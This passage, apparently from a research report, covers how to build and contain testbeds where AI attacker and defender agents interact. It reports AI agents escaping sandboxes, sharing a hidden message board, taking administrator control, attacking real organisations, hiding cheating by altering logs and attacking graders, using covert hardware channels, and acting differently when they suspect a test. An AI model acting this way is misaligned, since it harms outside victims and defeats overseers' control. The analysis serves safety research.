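measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's true positive rate (*t*) and false positive rate (*f*) are 90% and 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other. A defender that adapts may write longer or vaguer replies, which could change the judge's errors without making anyone safer. Researchers should therefore check the judge separately in each condition.

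They also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Baek and colleagues distinguish attacks that change what a model writes, attacks that change what an agent decides or does, and attacks that cause a verified harmful change in the system. At the wholesaler, these might be a reply that endorses a false account number, an attempt to save the number, and a payment to the fraudster. If the agent doesn't have permission to edit the record, an attack could succeed at the first two levels without causing any loss.

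### What to record in every run

**Time to compromise** is the time from the attacker's first action to an event that the experimenter defines in advance, such as the first fraudulent payment. It can distinguish defences that otherwise look the same. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a defender on one web server of their small network, the attacker took four of the six flags whichever model was defending. But it took the first flag after 53 minutes with Opus 4.6 defending and 38 minutes with alias2-mini, compared with 29 minutes with no defender. These look like single runs, so the order may be due to chance.

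The average time to a successful attack leaves out runs in which the attacker never succeeds. Suppose five runs have an eight-hour limit, and the attacker succeeds after two, three and five hours in three of them and never in the other two. The average is 3.3 hours, even though the defender lasted the full eight hours in two runs. It is better to report the share of runs still safe at each hour, which here is 60% after three hours and 40% after five.

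**The share of agents reached** is the number compromised divided by the number in the system, recorded throughout the run. The experimenter must state whether "reached" means that an agent holds the payload, acts on it or causes harm, because the choice can change which design looks safest. Baek and colleagues compare two studies of how agents are connected. Chains of agents were particularly vulnerable in the study where the attacker altered messages to change the agents' answers, but they were among the arrangements that leaked less in the study where the attacker tried to extract private data. The share also counts all agents equally, though at the wholesaler a compromised billing agent can do much more damage than a compromised email assistant, so the platform should also report the money lost.

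**Ordinary work completed** is the share of legitimate tasks that the agents finish correctly and on time during the attack. On Tuesday the billing agent paid seven of ten invoices correctly, so the score was 70%. The experimenter should compare this score with one from a run with the same workload but no attacker, since the agents may miss some deadlines anyway.

**False alarms** need two figures, the share of legitimate messages flagged and the share of alarms that are false, because a defender that flags few legitimate messages can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the wholesaler gets 1,000 legitimate emails and 10 fraudulent ones a day. A security agent that flags 5% of the legitimate emails and 90% of the fraudulent ones raises 59 alarms, and 50 of them are false. The clerk, who can check 20 alarms a day, would leave 39 unchecked.

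A test can't measure false alarms properly unless the defender also sees plenty of innocent activity. *ZERO-APT* (2026), a framework in which one language model attacks while another looks for signs of the attack in computer logs, doesn't give all its defenders this activity. The weakest defender has no detection rules and reads logs that contain normal activity, while the next one up has four detection rules and reads clean logs. If the second defender does better, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the rules and how much from the clean logs.

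### Exploitability

None of these measures shows how well a defence would work against an attacker who had studied it. The figures below, which are invented, give the wholesaler's average loss, in thousands of pounds, for three attacks and three policies.

| | Block repeat senders | Hold changes for the clerk | Cap requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sender tries many messages | 0 | 5 | 10 |
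| A flood from new addresses | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| One careful request a week | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Blocking does better than holding against two of the three attacks, holding does better than capping against two, and capping does better than blocking against two. The ranking is circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. All three policies have the same average loss of £5,000, so a league table based on averages would show a tie, but a different mix of attacks could put any of them first.

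Exploitability is the most an opponent can gain against a fixed strategy. Blocking prevents all losses while the fraudster sends many messages from one address. But the fraudster can gain £10,000 by switching to one careful request a week, so the exploitability of blocking is £10,000.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version that covers all the players at once. It warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward a brittle player that exploits those opponents' particular flaws. For *N* players,

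exploitability = (1/*N*) × Σ (best payoff the player could get by switching alone − current payoff)

In the example, the fraudster could gain £10,000 by switching and the company could gain nothing, because it is already losing nothing, so the average gain is £5,000. If each side instead picks one of its three options at random every time, the expected loss is £5,000 whatever either of them switches to. Neither side can gain by switching, so exploitability is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The company still loses £5,000 on average. Low exploitability therefore means that an opponent can't easily do better than it already does, but the losses may still be high.

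That paper calculates the best reply exactly, which no platform can do for attacks written in ordinary language. A testbed can instead freeze the defender, let several strong attackers search for its weaknesses, and report the best result they find. That result is a minimum, since a better attacker might find more, so the testbed should also report how long the attackers searched.

Tests should also use attackers that the defender did not train against, since a defender is expected to do well against its training partner. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) acknowledges this about its own defender.

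### Testing for interdependence

A two-by-two experiment can show whether it matters that both sides adapt. The experimenter runs the same scenario with a fixed or an adapting attacker, and with a fixed or an adapting defender. Let *Y* be the outcome, with the first digit showing whether the attacker adapts and the second whether the defender does. These losses are also invented:

| Average loss per run | Defender fixed | Defender adapts |
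|---|---|---|
| Attacker fixed | Y00 = £4,000 | Y01 = £2,000 |
| Attacker adapts | Y10 = £20,000 | Y11 = £15,000 |

interaction = (Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00) = (15,000 − 20,000) − (2,000 − 4,000) = −£3,000

The defender's adaptation saves £5,000 against an adapting attacker and £2,000 against a fixed one. If the two effects added up, Y11 would be £18,000. A positive interaction would mean that the defender's adaptation helps less, or does harm, when the attacker can respond. For example, if a defender's new passwords kept leaking to an adapting attacker, Y11 might rise to £25,000 and the interaction would be +£7,000.

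The conclusion can depend on whether losses are compared in absolute or proportional terms. In the table, adaptation by the defender halves the loss from a fixed attacker and cuts the loss from an adapting one by only a quarter, but it saves more money against the adapting attacker. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. An interaction near zero also doesn't prove that the two sides ignored each other, because the defender might thwart some attacks and accidentally help others. The experimenter would have to check the logs for these offsetting effects.

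The comparison with fixed versions has to be fair. A fixed attacker should use the same model and make as many attempts as the adapting one, or the experiment will partly measure skill and persistence. It also shouldn't replay messages that an adapting attacker developed against the same defender, because those messages would carry over what that attacker learned. The fixed defender should keep its tools and rules but be unable to change them or remember earlier attempts.

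In the closest real example, Jain and colleagues varied the defender's memory and what the attacker believed about it. The same formula gives an interaction of +37 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points if we treat the battles as independent. This is good evidence that one side's set-up changes the effect of the other's. But the attacker adapted in all four conditions, so the experiment isn't the test described here.

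### How many runs would it take?

The number of runs needed to estimate a success rate *p* to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.05²

The required number of runs is largest, at 385, when *p* is 50%. Jain and colleagues used three attackers, three defenders and 21 scenarios, which makes 3 × 3 × 21 = 189 combinations, or cells. Estimating every cell this precisely could take 189 × 385 = 72,765 runs. They ran 945, or five per cell. One success in five runs is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 62%.

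Their battles lasted 6.6 minutes on average, so 72,765 of them would take about 11 months one after another, or a week with 50 running at once. The same number of 12-hour runs on a cyber range would take about a century one after another. Showing that an attack almost never works also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a success.

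However, few questions require a precise estimate for every cell. Estimating each defender's average over this set of attackers and scenarios takes only 385 runs per defender, or 1,155 in all. The real experiment's 315 battles per defender were nearly enough for that, but too few for precise estimates of individual cells.

The two-by-two experiment needs fewer runs than the full grid but more than a simple comparison. The interaction in success rates combines four uncertain estimates, so 385 runs in each of the four cells, or 1,540 in all, would measure it only to within about 10 percentage points.

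Several designs can reduce the number of runs:

- **Partial pooling.** A statistical model estimates all the cells together, so each borrows information from similar ones. If an attack works once in five tries, but the same attacker rarely beats that defender elsewhere, the model pulls the estimate down from 20%.
- **Stopping rules.** *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending the tests of a model on a task once the estimate is precise enough. Researchers have to set the rule in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will find effects that aren't there.
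- **Choosing the next test.** *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the results so far to decide which prompt to run next, and reports needing fewer samples than if it had spread them evenly.
- **Matched runs.** If pairs of runs from the same saved state have outcomes with a correlation of 0.75, a comparison needs only a quarter as many runs. Live models behave somewhat randomly, so the saving may be smaller.

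Pooling has the best support here. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend models that pool results, which can also show how hard each test item is and where the variation comes from. But pooling assumes that cells resemble one another, while a testbed for interdependent attacks is meant to find combinations that don't, so the statistical model needs terms for particular pairings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes such terms in a model fitted to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 harnesses. The paper notes that how well a model suits a harness can change the rankings even if the models' average effects stay the same. Any cell that looks unusual should get extra runs.

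More runs can't make up for too few scenarios. NIST points out that evaluators often fail to say whether they mean accuracy on the test or on the wider set of questions the test represents. If success rates varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, using 21 scenarios to estimate the average for all scenarios of that kind would leave a margin of error of about 9 points, even after a million runs of each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise separates variation in an agent's behaviour from uncertainty in the benchmark's overall estimate.

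### Models that recognise a test

A precise result can still be wrong if the agents can tell they are being tested and behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure this awareness. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested, or ask it whether a situation is a test and check how often it is right.

A newer model may recognise evaluations more often when asked, yet mention them less often unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 recognised an evaluation 12.5% of the time when asked and mentioned one unprompted 11.0% of the time. For Opus 4.6, recognition rose to 45.5% and unprompted mentions fell to 2.3%. A tester who only searched the transcripts for suspicion would have concluded that the newer model was less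 aware.

A model's recognition that it is in a test can bias the results either way. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid in reality, and so look too dangerous. One that thinks its behaviour is being tested may behave better than usual and look too safe. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) met both problems in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to plant malicious code with someone who had no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% it said its tool results were fabricated.

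*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the most obvious hazards may prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulation and that the right answer was probably to refuse, but it carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

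A better experiment would change the clues but keep the task the same. One version of the wholesaler could have suppliers with fake-sounding names and empty mailboxes, and another could have years of realistic correspondence. If the email assistant resists more attacks in the first version, the clues probably affect the results.

The *UK AISI* case study distinguishes between suspicion caused by a strange task and suspicion caused by a flaw in the simulated environment. A strange task would also make the model suspicious in real use, so the test may still be representative, but researchers need to fix a flawed environment. They can tell the two causes apart by also giving the model tasks from real deployments.

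Models have also shown this suspicion in real incidents. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the attack on Hugging Face, notes that OpenAI's agents recognised a well-known public test during the attack. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during one of the AI Security Institute's tests while describing the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This advice seems right, but it doesn't address the opposite error, in which a model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

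Their work also suggests that a platform that tests copies of its agents to estimate their goals may find the copies' answers to questions a poor guide. When asked directly, all seven models in one experiment consistently said that continuing the attack would harm real people, but six frequently continued anyway. The platform should therefore give the copy a task and watch what it does.

### Would the results hold outside the testbed?

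The noisy attacker in the cyber ranges probably made the defenders look better at detection than they were. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues leave open whether instructions alone can produce realistic stealth. Researchers could estimate how much noise inflates detection results by including attackers that make very different amounts of it, such as a slow scripted intruder or a skilled human tester. If the defender catches the AI attacker in half an hour but never catches the human, the half-hour figure is weak evidence of how quickly it would detect real intrusions.

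Relying on one family of models for any part of the test, not just the attacker, is another danger. Jain and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using GPT models, and accept that this may have influenced which weaknesses the benchmark contains. They also aimed for scenarios in which evenly matched models succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. This makes the benchmark better at telling models apart, but the overall success rate partly reflects the designers' choices and can't be used to estimate real risk. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run all of their simulated exercises, including those that tested Opus 5 itself. A simple check is to repeat some of the runs with a different family as attacker, judge or simulator, and see whether the conclusions hold.

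The most direct evidence would come from comparing the testbed with recorded incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues did this for the July incident. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, let the model continue from a summary, and used another model to simulate the responses of its tools. Mythos 5 continued the attack. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and it still attacked in every sample. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

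This is strong evidence that the original attack wasn't a fluke. It doesn't establish how often such incidents happen, because every run started from a point where the model was already about to attack. A harder test of a platform would start at the beginning of an incident that the platform's builders had not studied. They would have to predict which agents the attacker compromises, in what order and how quickly, before looking at the record.

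The platform also has to reproduce uneventful days and failed attacks. Published incidents are not enough to test this, because companies rarely publish failed attacks, and a simulation in which every attack ended in disaster would still match every disaster on record. The wholesaler could supply a few months of ordinary logs, including the frauds its staff caught. If the simulated company lost money to attacks every week and the real one had done so only twice in a year, the researchers would know that something in the simulation was wrong.

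## Can such a testbed be kept from harming real systems?

A realistic testbed needs attackers that persist and improvise, but they may not stay inside the test. In 2026, AI agents attacked real people or organisations during security tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody has published the number of tests that went safely, so we can't estimate from these cases how likely such an accident is. Several cases are detailed enough to show the cause. In some, agents broke out of a test that their developers had sealed, and in others somebody had accidentally left the test connected to the internet.

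### How OpenAI's agents broke out

The July attack on Hugging Face came from a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents ran on isolated machines with no direct internet access and got their software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the problem to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same password.

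OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the people in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board. By the end of the next day, the agents had reached the internet again and started a new board.

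Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and passwords they had found online to run commands on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to their test. METR, a research nonprofit, found that 1,206 supposedly isolated agents had sent over 70,000 messages and that over 700 took part in the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes mostly from OpenAI.

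OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI then shut down the test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The day before it made this link, agents had used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over part of its research cluster. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory two weeks earlier without fixing that flaw. So part of the failure was ordinary poor maintenance, which a more cautious operator could have avoided.

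Two features of the test made an escape more likely. First, OpenAI had removed the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the harness and instructions from its public products could cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems more than a hundredfold. Second, many of the tasks may have been impossible, and an agent with no acceptable way to give up has more reason to break the rules. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

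### Agents that were online by mistake

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in hacking puzzles from the same outside company. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude could attack. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

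- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts after deciding that it was on a complete replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran parts of the attack, it usually carried on.
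- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while assembling records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that a simple filter had selected for signs of internet access, so an incident could have escaped notice if the filter missed it or Claude misjudged it. METR has since agreed to investigate independently.

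*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini entered three real organisations in May through an unintended internet connection. According to Google, Gemini stopped each time, though only after getting in. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests before release.

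The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 is harder to classify. The model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and its copies coordinated through public repositories, so it clearly could reach systems outside the test. But Anderson doesn't say whether the institute intended to give it that access. If so, the model misused an approved connection, as some OpenAI agents did in May when they used other people's published credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face through an approved web service.

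An open connection is much easier to find than a flaw in a sealed system. The experimenter can try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine before each run and repeat the check during it. This takes seconds and would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the direct connection was closed and the agents had to find a way around it. The experimenter also can't use the check to predict what agents will do with a connection they are deliberately given.

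It would be risky to rely on the agent to notice the mistake. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated puzzle with a similar fault, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always said, correctly, that they thought the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network. But a testbed that depends on this could do a lot of damage before anyone finds out.

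### Trouble inside the range

Agents can also attack systems beyond their assigned targets without reaching the internet. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers that were blocked went on to attack the platform that ran the range, its management network and the defender's machine. In one experiment, the attacker and defender shared a management computer. The attacker read the defender's instructions there and used the administrator passwords in them to get past the defences.

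Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues dealt with the attacks on the platform by telling the attacker that the platform was out of bounds, and with the stolen instructions by putting the two agents on separate machines. Separate machines are the better remedy because they don't depend on the attacker obeying an instruction, which it may lose when the harness summarises a long run.

These failures harmed nobody outside the testbed, but they could ruin an experiment. A defender might look weak only because the test had leaked its passwords, and an attacker that controlled the platform might be able to change its own score. OpenAI found that some of its agents tried to hide their cheating by altering their message logs or attacking the program that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

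### Why groups are harder to contain

If each of 1,206 independent agents in a test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁶, or about 70%. On average, only about one would get out if the agents couldn't communicate, but all 1,206 might if they shared a message board. Copies of one model aren't really independent, so the true chance could be quite different, but communication would still multiply the consequences of any one discovery.

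Shared storage also lets later agents use what an earlier agent discovered, so stopping the earlier agent isn't enough. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control without having to repeat the original break-in.

The agents may also have made one another bolder. Anderson quotes an agent that justified continuing the attack partly by saying its "peers" were "doing it", though such agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson also cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. So coordination may not make agents much better at finding flaws, but it may help them more with combining flaws and acting before anyone responds.

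A testbed for interdependent attacks has to let agents communicate, so it can't be made safe by cutting them off from one another. At the simulated wholesaler, the billing agent has to read what the email assistant writes, because that is how the compromise spreads. The experimenter can only allow the links under study and close the rest, which is harder than closing everything. In OpenAI's own containment tests, agents communicated through the hardware they were running on, even without a network or shared files, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

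Monitoring is also harder, because a monitor that reads one agent's record at a time can miss an attack if each agent performs only a harmless-looking part of it. The monitor also has to watch agents with ordinary jobs, since Anthropic's translation agents sabotaged one another even though nobody had told them to attack.

### The safeguards and what they cost

The most important thing to remove from a testbed is any route to outside systems. Raftari proposes local copies of software libraries and decoy websites, with no path to any public system. Every service the agents can use must also be cut off, because OpenAI's agents got out through Artifactory's connection rather than their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new approach in which training takes place offline. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that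 the company no longer considers isolated environments sufficient by themselves.

A university testbed that rents its models must send text to the model company's servers, which a fully sealed network would block. It can keep the harness outside the sealed network and let only commands and their results pass through. Open models on local hardware don't need this connection, but they may be weaker attackers. Either way, the agents have no access to the live internet, so they can't look up a newly published flaw or deceive a real service. Decoy websites may look so empty that the agents recognise the test.

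**Synthetic identities** are invented people, companies and passwords that work only inside the testbed, so an agent that steals a synthetic password can't use it to open anything outside. But a plausible invented name may belong to a real company, as happened with Opus 4.7 and Gemini. The experimenter should check every name and address beforehand and direct all of them to simulated machines. An obviously fake name would be safer but less realistic. The testbed also needs a sealed network, because agents may find and use real passwords from outside the test, as OpenAI's agents did.

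**A separate control plane** keeps the tools for starting, recording and stopping the test on machines and accounts that the agents can't reach. The test loses little realism as long as the simulated company has its own monitoring system inside the testbed, where attackers can still search it.

**Isolating each agent** means giving it its own machine, storage and password, with only the links that the experiment needs. The experimenter replaces all the passwords and clears the storage after every run. This isolation makes the testbed less realistic, because real companies share accounts and machines. To study sharing, the experimenter can allow it among the agents in one run while keeping different runs apart.

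**Stop conditions** are events that automatically pause or end a run, such as contact with an unknown address or use of a password that the test didn't issue. Raftari suggests one risk level at which the run pauses for human review and a higher one at which the system ends that run and any related ones. The experimenter has to choose both levels beforehand. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Alerts therefore need to reach somebody with the authority and the duty to act on them.

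The stop also has to work quickly. In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site. But an agent making 30 requests a second, as agents did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, could make about 1,000 in that time. The control plane should therefore check actions that could do harm outside the testbed before they happen.

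Monitors should judge an agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read its models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Monitoring can take a lot of compute, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

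Stopping runs can also bias the results, because the most aggressive attacks are most likely to trigger a stop. If the experimenter counts those runs as successful defences, the company will look safer than it is. It is better to count them as unfinished, like the runs that reach a time limit.

The table gives the safeguard that would probably have made the most difference in each case. These are judgements, and for Gemini they rest on press accounts because Google had published no technical report when Raftari wrote. The table omits Meta's case because its cause is unclear.

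| Incident | What went wrong | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents broke out through a shared package service | A package service with no internet connection; separate passwords and storage would have hindered the message board |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The test was online by mistake | A connection check before each run |
| AI Security Institute's Mythos 5 test | Agents could use public code repositories | Local copies of the repositories |
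| Google's Gemini test | The test was reportedly online by mistake | A connection check; blocking any password from outside the test |
| Cyber range, attack on the platform | Agents could reach the machines that ran the test | A separate control plane |
| Cyber range, stolen instructions | Attacker and defender shared a computer | Separate machines |

Restoring the models' normal safeguards would also have helped. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But these filters block all hacking, so a testbed that used them would have no capable attacker. The instructions to stay within bounds in OpenAI's products may be a better compromise. They could leave the agent free to attack the simulated company, though it would be more obedient than a criminal's agent.

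### Testing the containment itself

Containment that nobody has attacked may have undiscovered holes. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new containment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. If a company with OpenAI's resources found holes in a system it had just strengthened, a university group should expect holes in its own. Tests of containment need a second barrier around them, since their purpose is to make an agent escape.

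Raftari's proposal, dated September 2026, would turn such tests into a controlled experiment on a simulated company. In one version, the network is sealed but contains planted weaknesses that an agent could combine to break the rules. In the other, the agent is told that it is offline, but it can reach a decoy network. The agent should notice the contradiction, stop and report it. An agent might pass one version and fail the other, so a testbed should include both.

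The experiment would vary five things: whether the task is solvable, how much time and computing power the agent gets, which tools it has, whether agents share storage, and whether the instructions describe the network correctly. It would start with a basic sandbox and add safeguards separately, then together, to measure what each contributes. Some tasks would be ones the agent should give up on immediately. Raftari predicts that letting agents stop after repeated failures will reduce breakout attempts on unsolved tasks without much reducing success on solvable ones. If so, this would be one of the easiest safeguards to adopt.

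This is only a design so far, with no reported experiment. Raftari accepts that some of the controls may cost too much or make tests less realistic. Planted weaknesses also can't show whether the real outer barrier has flaws, so the experiment would supplement rather than replace attacks on that barrier.

Raftari's way of scoring the containment also needs care. It gives six parts of the system, including the network, passwords and monitoring, a score *b* between 0 and 1. If failures are roughly independent, the overall score is the product:

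assurance = *b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*₆

With every score at 0.9, the result is about 0.53, which means a 47% chance of escape. This makes sense if each part blocks a different route out, because an agent then needs only one gap. If all six blocked the same route, the agent would have to beat every one, and its chance would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Both calculations assume that the parts fail independently, and Raftari warns that this isn't safe to assume when several controls rely on the same service or password. An experimenter should map every route from the agents to the outside, count the barriers on each one, and check whether a single stolen password would remove more than one barrier.

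## Would it help attackers more than defenders?

Even if no agent ever escapes a testbed, criminals could still use its contents if they got hold of them. Security researchers call this problem dual use, because the same thing serves both defence and attack. Attackers might want four parts of a testbed: its code, its scoring, its transcripts, and its records as training data. The evidence that these would help attackers is much stronger for some parts than for others.

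### What attackers could take from it

Attackers could point the testbed's code at real targets. The risk comes from the attacking agent's harness, since a simulated wholesaler can't be used to break into anything. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* describes one such harness, an open-source security-testing platform with more than 100 built-in tools. Its developer posted the first code in November 2025. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru saw it running at 21 internet addresses, one of which had been used to target real firewalls. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by November, about 4,200 copies of AI hacking tools were visible on the internet.

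NorForge's *Inside Cairn* (2026) examined exposed control panels for Cairn, an AI tool for security testing. It linked more than 20 of them to probable attackers, but many others seemed to belong to legitimate testers. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that attackers using Cairn got access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations.

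This is strong evidence that criminals use attack tools built for testers, but weaker evidence that a testbed would make things worse, because criminals have other options. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* describes a campaign that seems to have relied largely on Hermes, a general-purpose open-source agent. Another harness would help attackers little unless it were better than the free ones.

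The testbed's scoring might be more valuable to an attacker than its code. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a program that checks whether an attack worked supplies one. In *Trident* (2026), a small language model trained on such rewards attacked four automated defenders from the fourth CAGE network-defence challenge and worsened their scores by 628% on average. Attackers without the training only partly defeated the defenders. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents an environment built to produce records of successful attacks for training models.

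Both are research projects, so they show that the method works but not that criminals use it. *Trident*'s attacks also ran in simulators and might not work on real machines. A less skilled attacker could still practice on a testbed. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests how models handle hacking requests, acknowledges this risk for its own environments but considers it unlikely.

There is only indirect evidence that attackers would reuse a testbed's transcripts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May 2026 in which an attacker's agent downloaded published attack code and tried to use it. Unit 42 found no human instructions after the initial task. A transcript is less convenient than finished code, and recorded attacks often fail against a different model. A transcript of an attack on a weakness planted in the simulated wholesaler would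 be of little use to attackers, but one that reveals an unpatched flaw in widely used software could be very harmful.

The evidence is thinnest for the last route, where a testbed's records end up in the training data of later models. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk et al., 2026) warns that a model could recall a published solution instead of working it out. That would ruin the test, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model a better attacker. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that filtering attack examples out of training data does little good, because models can work out attacks by general reasoning. If so, accidentally adding a few more examples may do little harm.

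### The case for building it anyway

Zhuo and colleagues think defenders should build attacking agents despite these risks. Their argument starts from the attacker's costs:

average profit per attempt = chance of success × gain − cost

Suppose a fraud tailored to the wholesaler has a 1% chance of bringing in £8,000, so each attempt brings in £80 on average. If preparing it takes £500 of skilled labour, nobody will bother. If an agent can prepare it for £2, each attempt makes an average profit of £78, and the fraudster can repeat it against thousands of other companies. (These figures are invented.) On this view, the shortage of skilled attackers was small companies' main protection, and AI agents are ending it.

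Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards on AI models won't prevent these attacks, because an attacker can download an open model, remove its tendency to refuse and run it where nobody is watching. They expect the attacks to come anyway, so they want defenders to learn about them first. They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents that learn to attack through training instead of following a fixed procedure. These agents would stay inside audited cyber ranges, and their findings would help train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, which developers could release safely.

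Evidence since February has supported the prediction that criminals would use AI agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers now use multi-agent frameworks in real intrusions, which weakens the objection, considered by Zhuo and colleagues, that criminals might make little use of agents. However, security testers had openly released some of the tools that criminals adopted, which is a reason to be careful about what to publish from a testbed.

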